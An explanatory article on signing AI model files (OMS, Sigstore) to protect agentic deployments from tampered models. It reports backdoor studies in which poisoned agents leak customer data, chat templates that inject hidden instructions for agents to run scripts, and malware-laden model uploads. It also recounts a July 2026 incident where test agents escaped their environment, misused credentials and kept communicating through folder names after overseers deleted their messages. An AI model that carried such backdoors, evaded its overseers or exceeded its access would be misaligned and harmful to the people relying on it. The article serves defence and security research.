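# Cryptographic model signing as a defence against tampered AI models in agentic systems

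## What a model signature is and what it guarantees

A model signature is a digital signature over the files that make up an AI model. Anyone who receives the model can use the signature to check who released those files and whether they have changed since. Software publishers have signed their programs for decades, but the practice is much newer for AI models. The open specification for it, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), came out in June 2025.

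The check matters most when a model drives an agent, a system in which the model's output triggers actions through tools, accounts or machines. Someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can ignore it, but an agent may have sent a file or made a payment before anyone sees the output. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that a single tampered model could be used to steal data, misuse system access or cause failures across critical infrastructure.

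### The files and the route they take

A model is distributed as a directory of files. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026), a guide to the layout common on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists the usual contents. The biggest files hold the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. A configuration file records settings that the loading program needs, and tokenizer files hold the rules for splitting text into the units the model processes. Many models also include a chat template, a small script that formats every prompt before it goes to the model, and some include their own Python code.

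In *MyTinyLLaMA*, a small model that the user bryaner uploaded to Hugging Face, the weights take up 4.4 gigabytes, the configuration 697 bytes and the chat template 424 bytes. Despite its size, the template can affect every conversation the model has. If a signature covered only the weights, an attacker could alter the template without invalidating the signature.

The organisation that makes and releases a model is its producer. The producer uploads the directory to a hub, a site that hosts models, and a consumer downloads it from there and runs it. Uploading is easy. The last line of a training script in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* pushes the finished model to the hub. A model often passes through several teams. An April 2025 post on Google's security blog described three stages, in which one team trains a large general model, a second trains it further for a particular task,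 and a third builds the result into an application. These teams, which may work for different companies, pass the model on through hubs, so the second team is both a consumer of the first model and the producer of the next.

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes the last step in delivering a model on KServe, an open-source platform for running models on clusters of servers. Each time a new copy of the model starts, a helper program downloads the files from a storage bucket or a hub to a shared disk, then exits. The model server loads the files, and an agent can begin sending it prompts and acting on the replies. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the helper downloads about 140 gigabytes at every start. The files at the download address can change, and in the usual set-up nothing checks what arrives. If an intruder has replaced the files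 in the bucket, the server starts normally and runs the replacement.

Tampering can happen well before that point. In July 2026, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the AI working group at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), said on OpenSSF's podcast that an insider at the producer could tamper with a model, an attacker could compromise the hub, or a stranger could download a model and upload it again under another name. He said there are examples of all three. Several accounts on Hugging Face offer Meta's Llama models, for instance. One belongs to Meta, and others belong to security researchers who posted malicious copies to show that users can't rely on a familiar name.

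### Digests, keys and certificates

Fernhill, an invented producer, has a model called *fernhill-1* that consists of three files. Fernhill wants customers to be able to recognise the genuine model wherever they download it from.

A model signature starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length string called a digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and even the smallest change to the file gives a completely different one. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so a 64-character digest can stand in for many gigabytes of model weights.

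Fernhill computes the digest of each file and writes the results into a list, the manifest. The digests here are invented and shortened:

| File | Contents | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | weights | 7c1e…a904 |
| tokenizer.json | rules for splitting text | e05b…13d7 |
| chat_template.jinja | prompt-formatting script | 41fa…c86e |

Fernhill next needs a key pair, which is two mathematically linked numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. A signing program combines the manifest *M* with the private key to produce a signature *s*. Anyone with the public key can check whether *s* matches *M*, but they can't use that key to produce a new signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that OMS puts the manifest and signature in a separate file, so Fernhill does not have to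 alter or repackage the model.

A customer then runs two tests, both of which must pass. According to the documentation for OpenSSF's signing tool, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the program first checks the signature against the manifest. It then recomputes the digests of the files on disk and compares them with the signed ones.

Suppose an attacker breaks into the hub and edits the chat template. Its digest no longer begins with 41fa, so the second test fails. The attacker can update that line of the manifest to match the edited template, but then the signature no longer matches the manifest and the first test fails. Creating a new signature that passes would require Fernhill's private key. The attacker can, however, sign the altered manifest with a different key. That signature will be valid, and it will fool any customer who accepts a valid signature from anybody. The attacker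 can also delete the signature file, which works on any customer willing to run unsigned models.

Customers therefore need to know which public key is Fernhill's, but a key is only a long number that doesn't identify its owner. A certificate is a signed document that binds a public key to an identity, such as a company, an email address or an automated build job. IEEE's *Digital signatures* describes the usual arrangement, in which a certificate authority that customers already trust issues the certificate. Some systems use a throwaway key with a short-lived certificate tied to a login, which is known as keyless signing.

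### The exact guarantee

A valid signature on *fernhill-1* establishes that these are the bytes the named signer signed, provided that the hash function and signature scheme are sound, the customer has the right public key or certificate, and the private key is still under the signer's sole control. The US standards institute NIST defines signed data as coming from an entity "in possession of the private key", which could be Fernhill or someone who has stolen its key.

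CoSAI defines the guarantee as assurance that nobody tampered with the files between the producer signing them and the consumer verifying them. If a saboteur corrupted the weights during training, Fernhill signed corrupted weights. Google therefore makes its own claims for signing conditional on the training infrastructure being trustworthy. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes someone makes to a file on the server after the check has passed.

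A valid signature does not mean that a model is safe, though customers can easily assume it does. CoSAI notes that signing by itself guarantees nothing about a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A producer can sign a malicious model as easily as a harmless one.

A valid signature does not mean that the model is current. Say Fernhill signed version 1 in January, found a serious flaw and signed version 2 in June. An attacker who controls the storage can put version 1 back with its January signature, and it will still pass verification. A different model signed by Fernhill would also pass. Kliukovkin points out both substitutions and has proposed a verification design for KServe that compares the model's name, and its version if it has one, with what the operator expected. The design leaves open how to ensure that the model is current.

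Fernhill's signature also doesn't mean that a bank has approved the model for an agent that can move money. The bank has to decide which signers and which models it accepts, and check each signature against that decision.

Another limit affects many people who run models on their own machines, because they often use a quantised copy, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that someone other than the producer usually makes this copy, so no signature connects it to the original.

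### Why reading the weights cannot replace the check

A model's origin matters largely because consumers cannot inspect a model and see that it is harmless. Google argued in 2023 that inspection is not enough to determine whether someone has planted bad behaviour in a model, and compared the task to finding malware by reverse-engineering a program. Maruseac said on the OpenSSF podcast that nobody can tell from the weights whether a model is malicious, and that people find out when they run it. Even running a model may not reveal a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, because the tester would have to happen to include the trigger.

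Two papers from November 2026 show that backdoors in small models can sometimes be detected from the changes to the model's weights. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, trained copies of a 270-million-parameter model, some with a backdoor that made generated code send its web requests to a different host. A script compared each copy's weights with the original's and listed the words most affected by the changes. A language model then read the list, and flagged 40 of 47 backdoored copies and 7 of 320 clean ones. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used a statistic on the weight changes to recover part of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors across two small models.

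Despite these results, a consumer could not rely on either method to vet a download. Bulut's method found none of 48 backdoors that came as adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights, and none of 12 that changed a single character of a web address. It also wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean models. Khilar makes no claim about models much above a billion parameters, and quotes the conclusion of *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden behaviour in AI, that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

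Backdoor detection also has mathematical limits. Khilar reviews proofs that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient procedure could detect, even with access to every weight. In one class of networks, even unlimited computing power would not help. The proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly, so they don't rule out detecting backdoors that come from poisoned training data, the kind Bulut and Khilar studied.

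Both methods compare a model with an original that the inspector already trusts. If that original has been tampered with, the comparison uses the wrong baseline. So even where weight inspection works, the inspector first needs a way to know that the original is genuine, which a signature provides. Inspecting weights would also miss the attack on Fernhill's chat template, which left the weights unchanged.

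### Encrypted downloads and pinned digests

A sceptic could ask what a signature adds to the protections most engineers already have. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, describes having this conversation about ordinary software four or five times in a month. The connection to the registry already uses TLS, the encryption behind secure websites. The registry also publishes digests, and the user's project pins them, meaning that it records the expected digest and rejects any file that doesn't match. Nesbitt concedes that a signature adds very little that anyone can see on a day when nothing has gone wrong.

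TLS protects the file only from the point where the hub sends it, so if an intruder has swapped the file on the hub, TLS delivers the swapped file intact. A digest on the hub's own page is not much better, because an intruder who can replace the file may be able to replace the digest too. Pinning is stronger because the consumer keeps the record, out of the intruder's reach. It shows that the bytes have not changed since the consumer pinned them, but it cannot show "whether they were ever the right bytes", as Nesbitt puts it.

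Suppose the bank first downloads *fernhill-1* the day after the intruder edited the chat template, and pins what it received. Every later download of the altered model will match the pin, and if Fernhill notices and restores the genuine file, the pin will reject it. A check against Fernhill's signature would have failed on the first day. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) observed in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that nothing on the public hubs showed whether an uploaded model matched what its makers had intended in training.

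The objection holds only if Fernhill gives the bank the correct digest through a channel the attacker cannot touch. The pinned digest can then replace the signature for that release. But Fernhill has to send a new digest to every customer for every release, whereas a customer who holds the right public key can use it to check all releases.

Pins also catch version swaps that signature checks miss, because a pin on version 2 rejects version 1 even if version 1 has a valid signature. Kliukovkin's design for KServe offers both checks and computes the pinned digest from the manifest, so the pin covers the whole directory. For an agent with real permissions, it is sensible to verify the signature when the model first comes in and then pin that exact version.

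### From proposal to specification

In October 2023 Google proposed signing models with Sigstore, a set of services for signing software, and recording how they were built with SLSA, a specification for software build records. OpenSSF's working group released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool on 4 April 2025, with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer as partners. The release caused some trouble because early adopters were already using a test format that was incompatible with the final version. The group also wanted programmers to be able to write signing tools in languages other than Python, and on 25 June 2025 it published the format as a separate specification, OMS. The CoSAI paper, published on 29 September, recommended OMS as part of a larger plan in which producers also sign claims about how they built a model or how it scored on a test. Version 1.1 of the tool came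 out that October with support for keys held on hardware devices. By July 2026, Maruseac said on the OpenSSF podcast, the group was working on a second major version that would put a model's signature and all such claims in one file.

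## What a tampered model can do inside an agent

A language model only produces text. In an agent, a program reads that text before any person does and carries out any tool requests in it, using whatever passwords, keys and permissions the agent's owner has provided.

CoSAI gives three reasons why a compromised model is worse than ordinary compromised software: it has this power to act, it often feeds several workflows at once, and its failures tend to be subtle. Even an untampered model can answer the same prompt differently on different days, so staff may have to follow whole sessions to notice that something is wrong.

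### One agent with three credentials

Suppose the bank runs *fernhill-1* as an agent for its software team. The agent reads a shared mailbox where staff and customers report faults, writes fixes to the code repository, and deploys them to the bank's cloud account. Its credentials are a mailbox password, a repository token and a cloud key.

For example, an agent program might receive a message that a web page shows the wrong date. It passes the message to the model along with a list of tools. The model's reply names a tool for opening a file, and the program opens the file and sends the contents back. This exchange repeats, with further tool requests, until the fix is live. The program checks that each request is well formed and then runs it. It has no record of the reason for the request and nothing to compare the request with.

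Now suppose the bank's copy has a backdoor triggered by an odd phrase. Anyone who can write to the shared mailbox can send the phrase. The model might then call a tool that sends web requests and use it to send out the contents of the mailbox. Or it might commit a change that adds an administrator to the deployment settings, then deploy that change. The repository and the cloud provider will accept these requests because the credentials are valid. If other teams build on the same repository, the change goes into their services too.

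The agent's permissions limit what a tampered model can do. If a colleague has to approve every deployment, the agent can do little more than a chatbot at that step. But the bank bought the agent to save that colleague's time, so there will be pressure to drop the approval.

### Data theft

Experiments provide stronger evidence of this harm than incidents do. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) planted backdoors in agents built on small open models and measured how often the agents leaked data. It did this by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on examples of a particular kind of task. Most of the examples showed an agent doing its job properly, but in a few, the agent sent the user's details to an outside server after a harmless-looking piece of text appeared.

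The researchers tested the agents on two standard benchmarks. In τ-Bench, the agent works for an online shop and uses tools to look up customers and change orders. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on websites. For each agent, they recorded how many tasks it completed and how often it leaked when the trigger was present.

A small share of poisoned training examples was enough to make the agents leak. Adding 40 poisoned examples to the shop agent's 4,000 clean ones had no effect, and adding 80 produced leaks in about 1% of tasks, but adding 100 produced leaks in 97%. On the web tasks, 454 poisoned examples, about 1% of the total, produced leaks 99% of the time. With 200 poisoned examples, Qwen models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all leaked in more than 99% of shop tasks, while a 3-billion-parameter model leaked in 47%.

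The compromised agents did their normal work about as well as clean ones. In one conversation that Boisvert and colleagues report, the trigger is a privacy notice in a customer's record. The agent sends a customer's name, address and payment details to an outside server, then finishes exchanging a 1,000-piece jigsaw for a 500-piece one. A test that only counted finished tasks would have passed this agent.

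The set-up favoured the attacker by giving the agent a tool that could send data to any address. Many working agents have a similar tool for logging or notifying other services. Boisvert and colleagues argue that a backdoor in an agent without open network access could instead email the data through an approved account. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

The known thefts and attempted thefts used other files that come with a model, not a backdoor in the weights. The software company JFrog reported one on 24 November 2026. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account on Hugging Face had uploaded a model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned that contained a credential stealer instead of weights. If a consumer allowed the model to run its own Python code, the stealer started before the loading program reached any weights.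 It collected the machine's settings, where operators often keep passwords and keys, and the token that lets a program act inside a cluster of servers. Then it copied everything to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. On the bank's server, the stolen data could have included the cloud key.

An AI agent had built and uploaded this model under the direction of an unidentified person. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's test run triggered the stealer on its own machine and published its API key and database password. Five hours later the same account, since renamed, uploaded a second model, which had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. The hub disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no real victim.

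A much larger search followed two days later. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. Calling these downloads "victims", as the title does, is generous, because one person can download a model several times and a download is not necessarily an infection. All five models were in GGUF, a format that packs the weights, settings and chat template into one file for people who run models on their own computers.

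An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of the models, which accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. Each file had a Windows trojan appended after the weights, where loading programs never read. The chat templates were clean until 26 November, when the account replaced them with templates that made the model begin every answer with a command. A user who pasted the command into a terminal would start the trojan. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the trojan targeted saved browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, keystrokes, screenshots and the webcam. Anyone who downloaded the models before 26 November has the trojan on disk but not the template that makes the model output the command.

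This attack depends on a person doing something foolish, so using the model in an agent adds little to it. The other three models in the scan were aimed at agents.

### Misuse of access

An account called timdedid had published those three, which were identical copies of one small model under different names, with 482 downloads in total. If a user's message contained the words "What is", the chat template added a fake system instruction to the prompt, telling any agent with access to the Windows command line to download a script and run it out of sight. The added text never appeared in the chat window. ThreatRoundup notes that loading the model does nothing by itself, and that the attack works only if the owner has allowed an agent to run commands. Investigators did not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown, and neither report on the models identifies an agent that ran it.

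By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but the files had already spread. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, reported that one of the timdedid models was still available on Ollama, another service for downloading models, where its page showed 173 downloads. The site's staff could identify the file without downloading it because its SHA-256 digest matched that of the malicious file in the scan.

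Researchers had demonstrated the method before anyone found it in use. Düzgün cites an experiment from earlier in 2026 in which Fogel and colleagues attacked 18 models through their chat templates, on four programs for running models. The altered templates could stay inactive until a trigger phrase appeared, and could take over an agent's tool calls.

Boisvert and colleagues also tested a misuse other than theft. They trained a web agent to go to an attacker's website when it met the trigger. It did so 69% of the time but completed only 5% of its tasks, because it had left the work it was given. An owner would notice that quickly. Leaking data is easier to hide because the agent can do it and then continue its task. In the bank's case, the extra administrator is the kind of misuse to worry about, because the commit that adds it also fixes the fault that staff reported.

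Attackers have also made money from access to computing power. In September 2026 someone began uploading fake versions of small test models from the well-known Chinese Qwen2 family, targeting people who run models on servers with graphics processors. According to a Russian news report, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026), the security company Pluto Security found 31 repositories under seven accounts, with more than 32,000 downloads. The most popular, with 28,412 downloads, contained a script instead of a model. The script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a system process and removed any rival miners. Some versions also gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

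The fakes ran only if the user agreed to let the model execute its own code. Hugging Face's automatic scanners looked for known malware and risky file formats, so they missed harmful code written in ordinary Python. After the hub removed the first group, 19 more repositories appeared within days. Pluto Security put the attacker's main earnings at about $5,000. It warned that the download counts do not show how many servers the malware infected, but some machines did run it.

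The fullest record of an agent misusing credentials comes from a case with no tampered model. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off some safeguards for the test, and that OpenAI believes the models were looking for the answers to a benchmark. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Most failed, according to Fortune (2026), and every destructive command the agents sent to the cloud provider was a dry run, which simulates an action without performing it.

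A model altered to do harm might skip the dry run, though this is an inference. The July agents were far more capable than any model in the cases above, but how they moved is still relevant. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes an agent that picked up one credential after another, including a shared one that had administrator rights over several clusters because of a configuration error. The bank's agent would start with three credentials, without having to steal them.

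### Cascading failure

There is much less evidence for this harm. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* warns that one compromised model can "trigger cascading failures, or even physically damage equipment or harm humans". The post gives no example, and its purpose is to announce that NVIDIA signs the models on its own hub. CoSAI's similar warning about critical infrastructure is also a general claim.

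If ten of the bank's agents run the same altered copy, they all have the same backdoor, and one message sent to all ten mailboxes would trigger it in every agent. If a server fetches the model each time it starts, as in Kliukovkin's account of KServe, every new copy of the server gets the altered version. Boisvert and colleagues argue that because a few base models supply much of the industry, a backdoor in one could reach thousands of deployments. These are reasons to take the idea of cascading failures seriously, but none shows that the failures would cause further failures elsewhere, which is what "cascading" ought to mean.

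The nearest observed case is again OpenAI's test. Simon Willison's timeline starts on 26 June, when the agents broke into Artifactory, a server that stores software packages. On 4 July their activity overloaded the server and caused an outage. The agents had also been leaving messages for one another. OpenAI deleted the messages and fixed the flaw, but by 8 July the agents were communicating again through the names of folders on the same server. When one agent found a working password for an outside organisation in a public archive of leaked data, it posted where to find it for the others.

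In the July incident, one agent's discovery spread to others, a shared service went down, and the trouble crossed from one company to another. Breached.Company counts four published accounts of the incident, including one by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, and reports that they corroborate each other on the forensics. But these were untampered models working on the same test, so the incident doesn't show whether a tampered model would persuade untampered ones to follow it.

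Pluto Security saw a smaller incident with the fake Qwen2 models. Nine machines, apparently in one cluster, began mining at the same moment and stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator stepped in. One bad download had probably reached all nine, and nothing in the report suggests that it brought down other systems.

Shared add-ons are another possible route of attack. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes work by Qu and colleagues on registries of skills, which are packages of instructions that agents can install. A single malicious entry could reach every agent that installs community skills automatically. A signature on the model would not cover a skill the agent installed later.

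In its planning, the bank can treat data theft and misuse of access as established risks of running untrusted models. The risk of cascading failure is a reason not to make every agent depend on one unchecked copy, but nobody can yet quantify that risk.

### Retraining a backdoored model

Many companies fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data before they use it. Boisvert and colleagues tested whether this removes anything an attacker has planted. They took models that already had the backdoor and continued training them on clean examples only.

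The extra training for the shop agent used between 1,000 and 5,000 examples, most of them general practice in calling tools and 70 from an airline's customer service. The agent was then tested on airline tasks. The extra training for the web agent used the original training set with every poisoned example removed, which favours the defender about as much as a test can. The shop agent still leaked more than 90% of the time and the web agent 100%. At first the extra training also made the agents better at their real tasks, so the developer would have had good reason to be pleased with the results.

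These models had been trained on a large share of poisoned examples, half for the shop agent and a quarter for the web agent. A backdoor planted with fewer examples might be easier to remove. A second experiment partly addresses this, because it began with a shop agent trained on only 5% poisoned examples. The researchers trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and earns a reward for success. After three rounds on 200 clean tasks, its success rate had risen from 35% to 45%, but its leak rate had only gone from 99.7% to 99.6%. This makes sense, because the reward depended only on finishing the task and the trigger never appeared during this training, so the model was never penalised for leaking.

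Others have found the same with different models. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, cites studies in which backdoors in pretrained models persisted through later adaptation and carried over to new tasks.

Detection did no better than retraining. One method, Watch the Weights, checks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed the model. It flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of harmless shop-benchmark tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks, which makes it useless in practice. Boisvert and colleagues blame the data they used to define normal behaviour, so a developer with better data might get better results. They also ran four safety models over the poisoned training examples. None flagged more than 8% of them, and the one that flagged the most also flagged over half of the clean shop examples.

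An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the training data. Developers often collect training examples by recording a strong agent as it works on live websites. When the researchers hid instructions in the pages and tools that such an agent used, a smaller model trained on the recordings learned the backdoor. The training raised the success rate of the hidden instructions on that model from 17% to 100% in the shop and from 41% to 92% on the web. A producer who unknowingly trained on such recordings would sign the backdoored model in good faith.

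A company that fine-tunes other people's models should verify each model's signature before fine-tuning starts. If the download was altered to include a backdoor, the fine-tuned model will probably contain it too, and the company will then sign that model with its own key.

### Tampering at the hub and during training

In the November and October cases, the attackers uploaded their own files. Signatures, however, are mainly meant for cases where someone changes the files of a producer the consumer rightly trusts. The July break-in raised the possibility that this had happened on the largest hub.

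Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the intruders had reached internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had "found no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models". According to noze's summary of the company's later, much more detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the agents gained permission to change the company's source code and opened a request to see how its build system would respond. Reviewers found no unauthorised change to the code, and the published software packages matched their expected digests.

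The agents had administrator rights over several internal clusters, which raises the question of whether they could have altered hosted models. Neither noze nor Dubach reports that those rights extended to the storage where the models are kept. Dubach warns against reading too much into the reassuring findings. A lack of evidence of tampering in the logs does not show that tampering was impossible. The finding on software packages is stronger because the company could compare each package with a digest. Customers can do the same for any hosted model that has a signature or whose digest they pinned before July, but they have to rely on the hub's assurances for the rest.

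Sabotage can also come from inside the organisation producing the model. On the OpenSSF podcast, Maruseac said that interns had sabotaged other interns' training jobs. Long training runs periodically save a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model, so that they can restart after a fault. The saboteur changed a checkpoint, the job restarted from it, and the finished model had poor accuracy. Maruseac gave no names, dates or figures, so the account shows only that such sabotage happens.

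A signature on the finished model would have been valid despite the tampering. The training system could have caught the change only by signing each checkpoint as it saved it, with a key the interns couldn't use, and checking the signature before restarting. CoSAI similarly recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider can tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication.

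### Which attacks a signature check would have stopped

The cases fall into three groups. An altered copy is a trusted producer's model that someone changes before the consumer runs it. An impersonation is a new upload that uses a trusted name. A malicious publisher's own model is uploaded openly from the attacker's account, even if it builds on somebody else's weights. The Mir2k and timdedid models belong in the last group, though their names included references to Qwen and other people's work.

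Nearly all of these attacks would have failed if consumers had accepted only models with a valid signature from a short list of trusted publishers, and had checked every file, including code and templates, before loading anything. The list of publishers matters more than the cryptography because Mir2k could have signed its models too.

Downloading only from Meta's and Qwen's own accounts on Hugging Face would also have avoided every fake in the table, as long as Hugging Face itself had not been compromised. A signature still works when a file appears elsewhere, as the timdedid model did on Ollama.

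People who downloaded the "uncensored" models wanted something that the big producers don't release. A strict list would have blocked those models, and some users would have switched it off. The bank is in a better position because it can decide that no agent with a cloud key will ever run such a model.

Altered copies are the problem that signatures solve best, and they appear least often in this record. They may really be rare, but they are also the hardest to notice, since without a signature or an earlier digest there may be nothing to compare them with.

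| Case | Group | Would the check have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Interns' sabotage of training checkpoints (OpenSSF podcast) | Altered copy | Only if the training system signed and checked each checkpoint |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 (Hugging Face) | Altered copy feared, none found | Yes, if the intruders had changed a signed model |
| Researchers' look-alike Llama models (OpenSSF podcast) | Impersonation | Yes |
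| Fake Qwen2 models with miners, September–October 2026 (Antipov) | Impersonation | Yes |
| Fake Llama model that stole credentials, November 2026 (ThreatRoundup) | Impersonation | Yes |
| Two Mir2k models with a trojan, November 2026 (Düzgün) | Malicious publisher's own model | Yes, unless the consumer had put Mir2k on the list |
| Three timdedid models aimed at agents, November 2026 (Düzgün) | Malicious publisher's own model | Yes, including the copy on Ollama, unless the consumer had put timdedid on the list |

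## Choosing the files and producing the signature

A signature protects only the files that the signer put in the manifest, so Fernhill has to choose those files before signing. The safest choice is to include every file that a program reads when it loads or runs the model.

### Files that shape behaviour

| File | What an attacker could do if the signature left it out |
|---|---|
| Weights | Replace them with weights that contain a backdoor |
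| Configuration | Make the loading program use different code, or stop replies from ending properly |
| Tokenizer | Exchange two entries, so that one word comes out as another |
| Chat template | Add hidden instructions, as the timdedid account did in November 2026 |
| Bundled code | Run any program on the consumer's machine, if the consumer lets bundled code run |
| Adapters | Add a backdoor and leave the main weights alone |

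The tokenizer splits text for the model and converts the numbers that the model produces back into text. Suppose an attacker swaps the tokenizer's entries for "true" and "false" but leaves the weights and code exactly as Fernhill released them. When the bank's program queries the model about whether a fix passed its tests, the model outputs the number for "true", but the program receives the word "false".

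The configuration matters because, in Hugging Face's layout, it can name the Python code that the loading program should run, and that code can be in another repository. If Fernhill signed its code but not its configuration, an attacker could change only the configuration so that it pointed to different code.

Attackers can also add or delete files. Some loading programs automatically load an adapter if one is in the directory, and a model that has lost its chat template may run with a generic one. According to Sigstore's *model_signing* documentation, the tool makes a fresh manifest of the directory and treats any difference from the signed one as tampering, so it detects both added and deleted files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the second case on one of IBM's Granite models. Deleting config.json after signing makes the next check fail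 with a "Signature mismatch" error.

Some exclusions are harmless. People often download models with git, a version-control program that keeps its own records in the directory, and Sigstore's tool skips those records by default. IBM's *Signature verification* instructions for Granite also tell users to ignore git's files. One example in Sigstore's documentation leaves out README.md as well, which is harder to justify because people copy commands from a README and coding agents read it for instructions. The signature file has to stay out, since adding its own digest would change the file. Exclusions on the consumer's side also carry a risk. If the bank sets the checker to ignore a file that Fernhill signed, an attacker can change that file without causing verification to fail.

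### A study of unsigned wrappers

Many deployments put a wrapper around the model, a program that builds the prompt, sends it to the model and edits the reply before anyone sees it. The wrapper reads its settings from a metadata file. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) changed the output of fifteen deployments of open and closed models by editing only the wrapper and the metadata file, not the weights.

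The attack needs both files. The wrapper contains a hidden marker, and the metadata contains two digests, *a* and *h*. After each reply, the wrapper tests whether

HMAC*ₖ*(marker) = *a* and SHA-256(*N*(*W*)) = *h*

Here *W* is the text of the wrapper, and *N* removes comments and extra spaces. HMAC is a kind of digest that nobody can compute without the secret key *k*. If both parts of the test hold, the wrapper alters the reply; otherwise it passes the reply on unchanged. The two strings in the metadata would look meaningless, and someone reading the wrapper could mistake the test for an ordinary integrity check.

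In the five deployments that the paper covers most closely, the alteration took effect 91% to 100% of the time. Tools that scanned the metadata, the wrapper or the output reduced this to between 68% and 80%. Signing the weights and software packages, but not the wrapper and metadata, reduced it to between 75% and 82%. Even that small drop is puzzling, because the signature did not cover the files that carried the attack. Accuracy on six standard tests changed by less than two percentage points, so a developer who looked only at test scores would not have noticed the alteration.

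Arif and colleagues made only harmless alterations, such as adding a banner, a disclaimer or bold text. They also tried two subtler changes, reordering recommendations and reordering sources, which worked 17% and 0.5% of the time respectively. These rates were low mainly because few replies contained a list to reorder.

The wrapper edits the text after the model has finished, so the attack should work on any model, and testing it on fifteen deployments adds little evidence over testing it on a few. The published files don't contain the key *k*, so the attacker also has to get it onto the victim's machine, and an attacker who can do that may have easier options. The researchers also tried a cruder version with the trigger in the wrapper alone, which worked but was easier to spot. Checking digests of the two files would catch either version.

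The paper concedes that signing the whole bundle, including the wrapper and metadata, blocks the attack. The consumer still has to check that the signer is on its list of trusted publishers, because the attacker in the paper's scenario, who repackages someone else's model, could also sign the whole bundle.

Fernhill can't sign a wrapper that the bank wrote. Once the bank has checked Fernhill's signature, it should put the model, the wrapper and the settings in one directory and sign that directory with its own key. The agent's server can then check the bank's signature over everything it is about to run.

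### From files to a signature file

Sigstore's tool produces an OMS signature with a single command. Anyone who judges a signature, or writes a verifier in another programming language, needs to know what that command does.

The signing software first hashes each file. It can split a very large file into portions and hash each one separately, so that several processors can share the work.

The tool records the file names and digests in one manifest. If Fernhill signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the January tokenizer with the June weights, and every signature would still be valid. Red Hat makes this objection to file-by-file signing, and CoSAI adds that consumers would have to fetch and check a collection of signatures. The tool then puts the manifest into canonical form, an agreed order and layout. Otherwise, two computers could write the same list with different spacing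 and get different digests.

From the manifest, the tool computes a root digest, a single digest that stands for the whole model. Other documents, such as a build record, can use it to refer to the model. An early test format sorted the files by name, joined their digests together and hashed the result. For three files with digests *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃, that gives

*R* = SHA-256(*d*₁ ‖ *d*₂ ‖ *d*₃)

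where ‖ means joining end to end. securesign's *Model Transparency*, a modified copy of Sigstore's tool, has a command that prints a model's digest without signing anything. Hashing a model in portions gives a different root digest from hashing it file by file, so anyone who records one should record the method too.

The tool wraps all this in an in-toto statement. In-toto is an open format for claims about software. Each statement has a subject, which identifies the thing described, and a predicate, which holds the claim.

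The statement then goes into a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE). The signer signs a string made up of the label "DSSEv1", the length and name of the document type, and the length and text of the statement. Including the type prevents an attacker from passing off a signature on one kind of document as a signature on another.

Finally, the tool puts the envelope in a Sigstore bundle with the material needed to check the signature. Depending on the signing method, this material is a public key, a certificate chain, or a certificate with an entry from a transparency log (a public record of signing events). The tool saves the bundle beside the model, by default as model.sig.

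The field names of the outer layers are well established. *DSSE Envelope* (2024) sets out those of the envelope.

| Layer | Fields | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore bundle | mediaType, verificationMaterial, dsseEnvelope | Format version, material for checking the signature, and the envelope |
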